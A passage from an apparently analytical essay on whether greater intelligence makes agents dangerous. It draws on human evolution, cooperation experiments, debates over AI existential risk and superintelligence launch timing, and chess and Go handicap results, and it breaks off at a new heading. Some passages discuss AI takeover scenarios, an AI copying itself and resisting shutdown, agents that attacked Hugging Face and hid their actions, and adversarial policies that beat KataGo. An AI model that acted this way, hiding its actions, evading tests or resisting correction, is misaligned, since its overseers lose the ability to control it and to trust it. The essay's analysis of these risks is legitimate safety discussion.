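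These are shares of the problems people faced, not of how much each kind of problem contributed to brain growth. In the best-fitting scenario, only the problems people faced alone made brains larger. Cooperation made them smaller because people could leave some of the thinking to a clever partner. Fights between groups had much the same effect because they also involve partners.

Arms races like those Alexander described sometimes started in the model, but they never produced large brains that lasted. As rivals got cleverer, food became so hard to win that a big brain was no longer worth having. Females who bred early did better, and brain size either collapsed or rose and fell in cycles. Human-sized brains also appeared only when the benefits of learning declined slowly as skills built up. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may have made this possible, since a child among skilled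 adults can keep learning useful things for a long time.

González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, let brains in the model evolve from australopithecine size and reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven species. Hard foraging and something like accumulated culture were again responsible for the larger brains. In this version, selection favoured more ovarian follicles, not large brains directly, and the brain grew too because development had linked the two.

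The close match is impressive, but both versions include only females, while men do most of the fighting between groups in small societies. The contests are also only over energy, so they leave out killing a rival or taking his wife.

A model built around groups gives Alexander more support. Gavrilets (2015), in *Collective action and the collaborative brain*, studied how the ability to work together might evolve. If n people each make an effort x, their combined effort is:

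X = n^α × x

Here α is their ability to collaborate. When α is 1, eight people achieve eight times what one person does. When α is 1.5 they achieve about 23 times as much, and when it is 0.5 they achieve less than three times as much. A group working against nature needs a certain amount of effort to succeed, and each member is tempted to leave the work to the rest. In most of Gavrilets's simulations of this case, collaboration never developed. When groups compete with each other, any amount of effort can be too little if the other side makes more, and the ability to collaborate evolved under a much wider range of conditions. Gavrilets concludes that it probably evolved first through conflict between groups and that people later used it against nature.

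The results need not conflict, because one model is about brain size and the other is about a particular skill. Finding food may explain why the brain grew large, while rivals may have influenced what it was good at.

Comparisons between living species mostly support food as the explanation for large brains. *Why big brains?* (Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara, 2021) compared 83 primate and 85 carnivore species. Among primates, brain size was consistently associated with diet and somewhat associated with social life. Among carnivores, it was most strongly associated with the size of the home range and not associated with social life. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* tested 11 characteristics of primates and found that species that travel further each day have larger brains. Population density had a weaker effect, except on one region at the front of the brain, where its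 effect was about as strong as that of distance travelled.

These studies do not really test Alexander's idea, because group size and density are poor measures of how often animals clash with outsiders. In *Interactions with conspecific outsiders as drivers of cognitive evolution*, Ashton, Kennedy and Radford (2020) argue that dealing with outsiders takes a distinct "Napoleonic" intelligence, and that hardly anyone has tested this in other animals. For now, Alexander's theory is a plausible explanation of why people are so good at ganging up on each other, but there is more evidence against it than for it as an explanation of why they have large brains.

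### Knowledge that nobody could invent alone

In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died of malnutrition beside Cooper Creek in inland Australia, where the Yandruwandha people had long lived. The explorers ate their fill of nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha ground into flour, but they did not know how to prepare it safely and wasted away. John King, the only member of their party at the creek to survive, lived with the Yandruwandha until a rescue party found him.

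The anthropologist Joseph Henrich tells this story in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) to argue that human power comes less from individual brains than from culture, the skills and knowledge that people copy from each other and improve over generations. Burke and Wills had ordinary human intelligence and plenty of equipment, but they could not work out in a few weeks what the local people had learned over centuries.

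An experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues in 2007 supports the same conclusion. They gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and cause. On social problems, which included copying a solution someone had just demonstrated, the children were right about 74 per cent of the time and the apes about a third of the time. Adults would have outscored the chimpanzees on nearly every test, but adults have had years of teaching.

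*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) shows how copying could also have made brains grow. Its simulation begins with 50 groups of ten individuals who know nothing. A larger brain is harder to sustain but can hold more useful knowledge, which individuals work out for themselves or copy from others. Under fairly narrow conditions, knowledge builds up, so brains that can store and copy more of it do better, and knowledge builds up further. This requires accurate copying and plenty of knowledgeable people to copy from, but not an arms race. If copying becomes less accurate, brains should shrink again.

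Culture also explains the timing, which intelligence alone cannot. The physicists who built the atomic bomb had no better brains than Ice Age hunters, and perhaps slightly smaller ones, since some researchers think human brains have shrunk in the last few thousand years. But the physicists could draw on several centuries of written physics and a project that employed about 130,000 people at its peak.

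Intelligence was necessary but not sufficient for humans to become as dangerous as they are. The ability to learn from others is part of intelligence, and a chimpanzee could not learn physics from a teacher. But most of the increase in human power over the last ten thousand years came from stored knowledge and from cooperation among very large numbers of people.

A single brilliant machine with no factories, supplies or experience of the world might be nearly as helpless as Burke. But computers copy information very accurately. A physicist takes more than twenty years to train and never passes most of that knowledge on to anyone else. An AI system's skills are stored in files, and anyone who has the files can run thousands of copies the same afternoon. Richard Ngo lists copying and cultural learning among the ways AIs could go from human level to superintelligence. If Henrich is right, a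 large population of AIs might outdo people even if no single AI were more intelligent than a person.

This has a limit because, as Muthukrishna and colleagues found, relying heavily on copying helps only if some individuals know more than others. Identical copies can't learn from each other until they have had different experiences. But they start with much of what people have written down, so they would already know something about preparing the Yandruwandha's fern.

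### A trait that endangers its owner

David Klotz's *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) defends a claim close to premise 2, but on a much longer timescale. Klotz argues that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy in the history of life that endangers the species that has it, and calls this the "existential risk paradox". Horseshoe crabs have lasted about 450 million years without ever threatening their own survival, while *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 300,000 years and can already destroy itself in several ways.

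Klotz thinks humans are dangerous because they are intelligent. An agent that can change its surroundings in very general ways can also change them in ways it doesn't foresee, and the abilities that produce medicines also produce weapons. People took about 290,000 years to start farming and then only another 10,000 to build nuclear weapons. An artificial general intelligence would have the same flaw even if its goals were exactly what its makers intended, and it might cause harm faster.

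Comparing humans with horseshoe crabs is unfair because horseshoe crabs are a family of species, while humans are a single species. Horseshoe crabs have existed about 1,500 times as long as humans, but only about eight times as long as primates, which have existed for at least 55 million years. Klotz acknowledges that survivorship bias also favors the ancient lineages.

Creatures without intelligence can endanger themselves too. Klotz lists cyanobacteria among the great successes of evolution and mentions that they put oxygen into the atmosphere. That oxygen was poisonous to much of the life that existed then. It may also have destroyed the methane that was keeping the planet warm, and so helped to cover much of the Earth in ice. Cyanobacteria need sunlight and liquid water, so they may have come close to ruining their own habitat.

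Some bacteria can wipe themselves out by changing their environment. In 2018 Christoph Ratzke and colleagues grew a soil bacterium that made its surroundings so acidic that the entire population died. Animals can do something similar. In 1944 the US Coast Guard put 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island, off Alaska. By 1963 there were about 6,000, and they had eaten most of the lichen they needed in winter. After the next winter only about 40 were left, and the herd later died out.

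Klotz could answer that these were local populations, and that no bacterium or reindeer has ever put its whole species at risk in so many ways. That is fair, but it is a narrower claim than the paradox. Many organisms destroy what they live on, but most are too few or too confined to do it everywhere. People are unusual because they live everywhere and can act everywhere at once.

Intelligence also removes dangers. Smallpox was still infecting at least 10 million people a year in 1967, when WHO stepped up its campaign against the disease, and ten years later it was gone from nature. According to Klotz, the most compelling objection is that intelligence can prevent extinction. The reply is that no species has yet shown that it can save itself, and that people seem to create such dangers faster than they learn to control them.

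The first part of that reply is a little out of date. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid called Dimorphos and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. Deflecting an asteroid on course for Earth would work in roughly the same way. The second part is stronger, because the risk of extinction from natural causes was already tiny, so removing smallpox or asteroids can hardly make up for the risk from nuclear weapons. Eradicating smallpox also left people vulnerable to its use as a weapon. The Soviet Union, which had proposed the worldwide campaign in 1958, later produced the virus in bulk for that purpose, and most people born since the campaign ended have no immunity to it.

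So Klotz is probably right that general intelligence has raised humanity's own risk of extinction, at least since 1945. But it may not do so in every species. Klotz treats the short gap between farming and the atomic bomb as a sign of what any intelligent species would do, but humans are the only example we have, and their 290,000 years without farming fit Henrich's account at least as well.

### Whether cleverer people cooperate more

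In experiments, more intelligent people usually treat each other better, which is the opposite of what we might expect if intelligence by itself made agents dangerous. The economist Garrett Jones pooled results from prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. In this game, each player gains by cheating, but both do badly if both cheat. For every extra 100 points in a university's average score on the SAT entrance exam, its students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often.

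Different universities differ in many ways, so Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos ran a cleaner test, which they published in 2019. They gave volunteers a test of abstract reasoning and then put the higher and lower scorers in separate sessions. Each pair played the same game repeatedly. If both cooperated, each earned 48 points. If one cheated, the cheat earned 50 and the other player 12. If both cheated, each earned 25. After every round there was a 75 per cent chance of another, so a game lasted four rounds on average. Against a partner who cooperates until cheated and then never again, the expected earnings are:

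- always cooperating: 48 × 4 = 192
- always cheating: 50 + (25 × 3) = 125

Both groups began by cooperating about equally often. Cooperation then rose among the higher scorers until it was almost universal, and declined among the lower scorers. The lower scorers were less consistent in returning a partner's cooperation, and these small lapses added up. When Proto and colleagues cut the chance of another round to 50 per cent, the difference between the groups disappeared. Evidently the higher scorers were better at seeing when cooperation would benefit them, rather than just being nicer people.

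In experiments published in 2022, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos later mixed the two groups. The lower scorers earned more than they had among themselves, while the higher scorers earned less and punished cheating more harshly than they had with their equals. Overall, the mixed groups cooperated more than the separate ones. This is mildly encouraging about dealing with a more intelligent partner, but the experiments tested only the differences in ability found among laboratory volunteers.

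The rules of the game also protected the weaker players. Even those who did worst on the reasoning test could deprive a cheating partner of 25 points a round by refusing to cooperate. Suppose the cleverer player could keep taking 50 points a round whatever the other did. Cheating would then earn 50 × 4 = 200 points, compared with 192 for cooperating, and a player who was good at seeing which choice earned more points would cheat.

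## Two opposite conclusions from the same record

Human recklessness and malice are not necessarily a reason to fear a more intelligent agent. Some people expect humans to remain the real danger and think a machine can do harm only if somebody builds it badly or misuses it. Others hope for a wiser protector and see human recklessness as a reason to build one.

### The Argument from Human Frailty

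The claim that the danger will stay human appears mostly in interviews and opinion pieces. In 2023, when prominent AI scientists signed a statement about the risk of extinction, the roboticist Noel Sharkey responded by warning of "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned remarks like this into an argument with explicit premises, which they named the Argument from Human Frailty. Frailty here includes ignorance, bias, selfishness and recklessness, and the similar failings of companies and regulators. The argument runs:

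1. AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the frailties that matter.
3. So people can reduce existential risk from AI in this way.
4. They have good reasons to reduce these frailties anyway.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

Therefore there is little need to spend much on those scenarios.

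Premise 4 is hard to dispute. Careful companies and competent regulators would be worth having even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. Some of the dangers already exist, and they don't require an AI that intends harm. In 2022 researchers showed that they could easily repurpose a drug-discovery AI system to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some of them possibly deadlier than any already known.

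Swoboda and colleagues find premise 5 the easiest to doubt. People can have good reason to work on human failings and still work on other problems, unless doing both would take too many resources, which nobody has shown. The two kinds of work may also be hard to separate. A company that wants to test its systems carefully has to decide what to test for, and it will not look for a system that hides its plans unless somebody has thought about such systems.

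Premise 1 has a different problem, which is that it may have counterexamples. Scattered researchers might each publish a harmless result, and the results might be dangerous in combination. Or AI systems might do much of the research themselves, so that people did not make all the decisions that mattered. A defender of the argument can answer that somebody should have checked the combination, and that handing research to AI agents without proper supervision is careless. Swoboda and colleagues think these answers have merit but could make Premise 1 trivially true. If we can trace every counterexample to human frailty by looking far enough back, we can do the same for every harm that any technology has ever done, and the premise then gives no guidance about AI.

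The defender would do better to drop the claim that human frailty is always involved and argue instead that human error may be the part of AI risk that people can most easily correct. When a bridge collapses, gravity and bad welding are both to blame, but engineers inspect the welds because they can fix them. This claim is no longer trivial, because it would be false if even very careful people could not control a superintelligence. But testing it means studying superintelligence, which the argument was meant to make unnecessary.

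The frailties may also be impossible to cure. Swoboda and colleagues point out that leading AI scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree sharply about the danger, so at least one camp of experts must be fundamentally wrong. Competition makes matters worse. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a few companies and the other between two superpowers, and says that only money and physics hold them back. Even a company of careful people may release a system too early if it expects a rival to do so first.

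Flying is very safe even though pilots still get tired and overconfident. Airlines use checklists and second pilots, and investigators study each crash so that later crews can avoid another like it. This is probably the best reason for optimism about human frailty, since it shows that people can become safer without becoming wiser. But aviation needed many crashes to learn from. If a superintelligence did pose an existential risk, humanity would probably get only one chance to respond correctly, as Swoboda and colleagues note.

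### Misuse, carelessness and an AI with its own goals

Swoboda and colleagues group accidents with misuse and treat AI systems that pursue their own goals as a separate danger. Separating accidents from misuse also helps.

In *misuse*, a person wants the harm and the AI helps, as it would if it followed a terrorist's instructions for work on a virus. In *carelessness*, nobody wants the harm and the system is not working towards it. For example, hospital software might recommend the wrong doses because its makers trained it on bad records. In *independent action*, the system pursues something the people responsible for it do not want, and may continue when they try to stop it.

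Misuse, careless mistakes and an AI acting on its own goals call for different remedies. Misuse ends if the system has a better user, so passwords and police can help. A careless mistake usually stays fixed once somebody finds and corrects it. An AI acting on its own goals may have a reason to hide the fault or prevent the repair, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody changes it.

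Some cases belong in two of these categories. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) considers a state that accidentally loses control of its AI "in a hurried bid for superiority". The hurry is human carelessness, and with more time the engineers might have found the problem. But if the AI then copies itself elsewhere and resists being shut down, it is also acting independently. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a smaller example. People gave them the task but, on Hinton's account, the agents worked out for themselves how to hide what they were doing.

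Both descriptions can be true because one explains how the danger began and the other describes what people now have to deal with. If a zookeeper leaves a tiger's cage open, the keeper is to blame, but people nearby still need to know how tigers behave. The view that humans will remain the real danger is therefore often right about blame, but it does not follow that the danger will be as easy to stop as a human one.

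Misuse is not necessarily the milder danger. A dictator whose AI obeyed every order could deprive everyone else of any say in their future, and would no longer need the soldiers and officials who have sometimes refused to cooperate with dictators.

### Risks that build up and risks taken once

People have long hoped that a superintelligence could protect them from each other. In 2003 Bostrom argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that a superintelligence could reduce or eliminate other existential risks, such as people using advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. If superintelligence is possible, someone will probably build it eventually, so people will have to take that gamble whatever they do.

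Bostrom's 2014 book added a distinction that helps in comparing the gamble with the danger of waiting. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that a *state risk* comes from being in a situation and grows the longer the situation lasts. An asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because it has an extra year in which to hit. A *step risk* comes from moving to a new situation, and people take it once. Living with nuclear weapons is a state risk, and creating a superintelligence is mostly a step risk.

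Suppose, with invented numbers, that war and engineered diseases together have a 0.2 per cent chance of destroying humanity each year. Call this annual risk r. The chance of disaster within n years is:

1 − (1 − r)^n

This comes to about 2 per cent after ten years, 10 per cent after fifty and 18 per cent after a hundred. Suppose also that building a protector carries a one-off risk q of 5 per cent, but that a successful protector removes the annual risk completely. The two dangers are equal when:

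(1 − r)^n = 1 − q

n = ln(1 − q) ÷ ln(1 − r) = ln 0.95 ÷ ln 0.998 ≈ 26 years

The protector would make people less safe over the next ten years but safer over the next hundred. For anyone who cares about the next thousand years, it looks like the easy choice.

The example depends heavily on the protector removing the annual risk completely. If it only halved the risk, breaking even would take about 51 years. The example also assumes that people must build the protector now or never, when they could spend a few years making it safer first.

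Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, allows for this. If research cuts q by a fraction g each year, one more year of waiting makes the launch safer by about g × q. But it also exposes people to the annual risk, which costs them about r × (1 − q), since a disaster in that year matters only if the launch would have succeeded. They should wait until the gain has shrunk to match the cost:

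g × q = r × (1 − q)

q = r ÷ (r + g)

Binder assumes an annual risk, r, of 0.1 per cent and research that cuts the one-off risk, q, by 10 per cent a year, so people should launch when q has fallen to about 1 per cent. In the invented example, r is twice as high, so they should launch when q reaches about 2 per cent. Starting from 5 per cent, q would take about nine years to fall that far. Waiting those nine years and then launching would carry a total risk of just under 4 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for building the protector at once.

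But the people deciding may not be considering humanity as a whole. A government that feared a nuclear attack might put the risk to its own survival at 1 per cent a year. By the same formula, it would then accept a risk of up to 0.01 ÷ 0.11, or about 9 per cent, to launch an AI system, and everyone else would have to share that risk. Binder concludes that publishing a new safety technique could make the world more dangerous, if it made a system safe enough for a frightened government to launch but not safe enough for humanity.

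### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is willing to take much larger risks. He compares building superintelligence to heart surgery that may kill the patient, who will die of the disease without it, whereas critics have compared it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure ageing as well as help to prevent wars and counter new biological weapons.

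In Bostrom's simplest model, people now alive have 40 years left on average. With superintelligent medicine they would stay as healthy as 20-year-olds and live about 1,400 years more. If launching it immediately has a chance x of killing everyone, it still raises average life expectancy as long as:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 97 per cent

Bostrom then assumes that safety improves with time. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the formula in the paper's appendix implies that the best wait before launching is about eight months when the initial risk is 20 per cent, and about nine years when it is 50 per cent. In both cases people would launch at a risk of nearly 19 per cent, compared with 1 per cent in Binder's example.

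The models are very similar, and their results differ almost entirely because they count different harms from waiting. Binder counts the extinction of humanity, at 0.1 per cent a year, while Bostrom counts every death, at 2.5 per cent a year, mostly from disease and old age. Most of the benefit of Bostrom's superintelligence therefore comes from curing people rather than keeping the peace. Killings make up only about 1.1 per cent of deaths, so by the same calculation a protector that ended war and murder but cured nothing would be worth a risk of only about 1.1 per cent. That figure is too low, because victims of violence tend to be young and it leaves out a possible nuclear war, but the world would have to be extraordinarily violent for it to approach 97 per cent.

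More elaborate versions of the model make people more cautious, for example by assuming that they value their next ten years more than ten years a millennium from now, but the best delay is still usually fairly short. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once engineers have the finished system, so he advises pausing just before it is put to use, or being "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a clumsy pause could drive the work into secret or military projects, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

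The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Häggström finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A fair complaint is that the paper's model counts only people who are already alive, and gives no weight to the loss of later generations if everyone dies. Bostrom knows this, and wrote in a preface to the online version that an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk had been set aside for future work. In 2014 Bostrom had judged the dangers of waiting to be low compared with those of the transition to AI. Even then there was a case for hurrying, because the perspective of people now alive "favors speed", according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book.

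### Who would control the protector

If people are too reckless to be trusted with nuclear weapons, they may also be too reckless to safely build a superintelligence to protect them. In the invented example, more recklessness raises the annual risk r, which is a reason to build the protector, but it also raises the one-off risk q, which is a reason not to.

The builders of a superintelligent protector would have to give it goals, and other people might not like their choice. China would see a superintelligence that enforced peace on behalf of the United States as a weapon, and the United States would see a Chinese one the same way. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which the threat of sabotage by rivals deters any state from an aggressive bid to dominate AI, much as the threat of retaliation deters a nuclear attack. This might restrain a reckless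 government, but it would also make it hard for any one country to build a protector for everybody, and trying to build one could even start a war.

Even if all governments agreed to build a superintelligence together, they would still have to decide whether it should stop only wars that might end humanity or smaller ones too, and whether it should stop a revolution against a tyrant. In 2003 Bostrom warned that a superintelligence might create a false utopia, one that seemed desirable beforehand but had irreversibly lost something people need to flourish. A worse outcome would be suffering on an enormous scale, which *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) argues is about as probable as extinction and as serious. Binder's model leaves out such outcomes, so the level of risk it treats as acceptable may be too high.

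Even a protector with excellent goals might leave people without a say. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said of intelligent computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be a disaster however kind the owner was. Sparrow uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one agent dominates another if it has the power to interfere in the other's choices and nothing forces it to respect the other's interests, even if it never uses that power. A democratic government can have power over people without dominating them because they can challenge its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.

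The makers of a more intelligent machine might try to build it so that it could never want to act against people. Sparrow doubts that they could do this, and points out that making its goals permanent would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of people's interests.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that being dominated by the right kind of agent might not be so bad. Luck says that Sparrow's argument, if it works, also gives people a reason to hope that there is no God, even a good one. Luck imagines a future humanity that has grown rich and decadent and decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might one day threaten its comforts. A friendly AI that could never act against human interests would have to let this happen. Luck thinks it would be better to have an AI that could override people and would stop them. Parents have this kind of power over their children,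 and most people think they should.

Luck acknowledges that the comparison with parents has limits. Adults are not vulnerable in the way that children are, and Luck is not particularly confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of agent. Parents also lose most of their power when their children grow up. Luck may well be right that people could be better off under a good master, but coping requires having a real say as well as surviving, and people could lose that say even under an AI that Luck would approve of.

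Sparrow, on the other hand, sets a higher standard than coping requires. People can have a real say over their future without being able to overrule every authority. Most citizens cannot reverse a constitutional court's judgments, but they can choose their government and, with enough support, change the constitution. A protector that prevented engineered pandemics and nuclear war and left everything else alone might also be tolerable, provided people could change its instructions.

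That condition is hard to meet. If any one government could switch the protector off, the government that most wanted a war would do so first. If nobody could, people would have a say only for as long as the protector allowed it. Perhaps most of the world's governments could control the switch jointly, so that none could use it alone. But the switch would still have to work against an agent more intelligent than all the people controlling it.

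## What a lead in intelligence is worth

Whether people could keep control of such a switch depends on how much power an agent gains by being more intelligent, the subject of premise 3. This is easiest to measure in games, because players have recorded millions of results and the stronger side can give up some of its pieces to make a game fair. The pieces it gives up show how much material offsets a lead in skill.

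### What ratings predict

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that most chess players use. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

- a lead of 400 points: 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.91
- a lead of 800 points: 1 ÷ (1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.99

Every further 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, so as the lead grows, the weaker player soon has almost no chance. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal estimated their own rating at about 1,100 and the chess program Stockfish 14's at about 3,550. At those ratings, titotal should win about one game in 1.3 million.

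Chess ratings are calculated from results, so they show who wins but not why. Stockfish can only play chess, so it has very little general intelligence. Chess therefore tests only how far better prediction and planning can make up for having fewer resources.

The value of a lead in intelligence also depends on the game. Nobody can build up a 400-point lead at tossing coins. Two careful players always draw at noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence would do no better against a careful opponent than a bright eight-year-old would.

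### Playing without a queen

The amateur chess player titotal lost only one game in ten when Stockfish started without its queen. The results were about even when Stockfish started without either bishop. When Stockfish was missing one rook, titotal lost about 20 games before drawing one, and needed about 30 more to win one.

titotal's method was to avoid blunders and swap pieces at every chance. On the usual scale, where a pawn is worth 1 and a queen 9, each side starts with 39 points. Without its queen Stockfish has 30, so its opponent is 30 per cent ahead. Once both sides have swapped off all their bishops and knights, the score is 27 to 18 and the lead is 50 per cent. There are also fewer pieces left to set traps with. titotal concluded that there will always be some imbalance of resources that intelligence can't overcome.

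That still seems right, but the imbalance is now much larger than titotal's games suggested. Stockfish chooses moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* pointed out that it therefore gives up on attacks that a human might well fail to stop. Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program, now has versions trained for handicap games against networks that imitate human players.

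The training made a large difference. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that grandmaster David Navara comfortably beat an ordinary version that started without a knight. Nine months later the specially trained version beat Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the handicap versions on home computers, has since matched them against some of the best players in the world. The table lists Leela's points first.

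| Leela starts without | Opponent | Opponent's time for the game | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight (before special training) | David Navara, March 2024 | mostly 3 minutes | 3–7 |
| A knight | Awonder Liang, December 2024 | mostly 3 minutes | 9.5–4.5 |
| A knight | Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 60 minutes | 3.5–4.5 |
| A knight | Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | 3 minutes | 8.5–0.5 |
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | a few minutes | 14–2 |
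| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | 3 minutes | 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | 90 minutes | 22–9 |
| A queen, against an opponent without a knight | Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | 3 minutes | 14–20 |

Players also got a few extra seconds per move, or 30 in the long games. Caruana was ranked second in the world when he lost, according to a post in the thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, which includes Blass (2025). Kaufman (2025) reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura expected the missing rook to help him more than it did.

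The newest result comes from the most lopsided handicap. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 games in which Leela gave up a queen for a knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower speed on offer, and only Xiong came out ahead. Wins against Leela took more than 70 moves on average, even though it started from a position most players would resign.

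Time to think matters nearly as much as pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares long games with three-minute games in which Leela had the same handicap of a rook. Leela performed at a rating of 2,909 in the fast games and 2,321 in the long ones. It moved quickly in both, so the extra time was worth roughly 600 points to the humans. Under Elo's formula, a 600-point advantage raises a player's expected score from 50 to 97 per cent.

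Kaufman estimates from Jerusalem that a player rated about 2,400 would break even in long games against Leela if Leela played without a rook. If full-strength Leela is about as good as Stockfish, the rook is worth about 1,150 rating points, and without it the same player could expect to score about one point in 750 games. This comparison is rough because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs. But it suggests that an extra rook and plenty of time can make up for a difference in skill that would otherwise leave the player almost no chance.

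An extra rook is also worth less to someone who doesn't know how to use it. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, puts the value of an extra knight at about 1,000 points for a strong master, perhaps 600 for a good club player and 50 for an average eight-year-old. In Jerusalem, nobody won a game in which another program judged their play less than 97 per cent accurate.

Some of the online evidence overstates Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who keep winning get bored and leave, while those who keep losing stay to try again, and that many rush because Leela moves fast. Even so, a commenter who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess in their life beat Leela online within about ten games when it started without its bishops and knights.

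### The ring of stones

The weaker side can sometimes win without a head start if it finds a flaw in its opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo, with no limit on the number of games. The second program won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched deeply enough to beat any human.

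The attacking program beat KataGo without being good at Go. It let KataGo form a ring around a group of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until too late, although human players see it easily. In February 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick from the attacker's games and beat KataGo 14 times out of 15 without computer help during play.

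Amateurs can beat the attacking program, the attacking program beats KataGo, and KataGo beats every professional. No single scale of ability can describe that.

KataGo's developer added positions containing the ring to its training, and the original attack stopped working. The researchers then retrained the attacker, and it won 47 per cent of its games against the improved program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, went on to test three defences:

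- *More training on the ring.* A new attacker won 56 per cent of games against KataGo's network of May 2024, even when KataGo searched very deeply. An earlier network also fell to a different trick, in which it gave away two stones for nothing.
- *An arms race.* The team trained attacker and defender against each other for nine rounds. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, then beat the final defender 81 per cent of the time, though it did worse when the defender searched more.
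- *A different kind of neural network.* This lost to the ring as well.

Pelrine also beat a defended network by hand in March 2024, in a game listed on *Adversarial policies in Go*, though with the program's search set to the minimum. Later that year, *ResTNet* (2024) described a new design that greatly reduced the original attack's win rate, which had been about 70 per cent. But earlier defences had also stopped the original attack and then failed against new ones. Later programs have made the flaw harder to exploit, but nobody has shown that they have removed it.

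This is encouraging, because it means that an agent can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness they can use. But a program found the weakness by playing an enormous number of games against an opponent that never learned from them. A general can rarely practise a battle that way before fighting it. The companies that build AI systems have a similar advantage while they hold the only copies, since they can test a system as often as they like. They lose it if the system escapes or can tell a test from real use.

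Go also shows that a lead can be smaller than it looks. In 2026 Shin Jin-seo, one of the best human players, beat KataGo two games to one after starting with only two extra stones. He apparently used no trick of this kind.

### From the board to the world

Both chess players can see the whole board, but in the real world people hide things, and titotal thinks secrets, betrayals, new technology and the number of possible plans all favour the more intelligent side. Hidden information hasn't protected people in games. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker, where players can't see each other's cards.

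Poker also involves luck, so Pluribus had to play thousands of hands before its advantage was clear. Luck matters less as the number of contests grows. If one side has a 55 per cent chance of winning each of a series of separate, equally important contests, it has about an 84 per cent chance of winning most of 101 contests and a 99.9 per cent chance of winning most of 1,001. A side that is slightly better at running companies could therefore become much wealthier than its competitor.

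A forum post, *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, concludes that a machine could take over by being slightly but consistently better at most decisions. But the post builds success into its definition of intelligence, and it overlooks contests in which one defeat is final. If an AI had to hide a hundred thefts from its owners and had a 99 per cent chance of hiding each one, it would hide them all only 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100).

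A chess program can also test moves without playing them, because it has the exact rules of the game, whereas nobody knows all the rules that govern a human cell. Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the mistaken belief that thought alone can solve problems like ageing, which also require experiments that take years. Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018) similarly argues that even a very clever machine would have to test its ideas to learn about the world.

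A superintelligence would have to wait for the results of experiments, which counts against stories in which a machine invents irresistible weapons over a weekend. But people have to wait too, so its advantage in research would depend on whether it needed fewer experiments or could run more at once. Some ways of gaining power also need no new science. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, used an ordinary software flaw.

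Humans would start far ahead of an AI, unlike chess players, who normally start level. They own the power stations, the factories and the armies, and titotal remarks that an AI would find it hard to outthink a missile heading for its server farm at 800 kilometres an hour. Readers replied that people would first have to find out that they had an enemy, and that detecting deceit also depends on intelligence. People might give many of those resources to an AI that seemed to be helping before anyone thought of using them against it. This seems to be the most important difference from chess, where Leela can't persuade its opponent to give it a rook.

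### Beetles, mice and dictators

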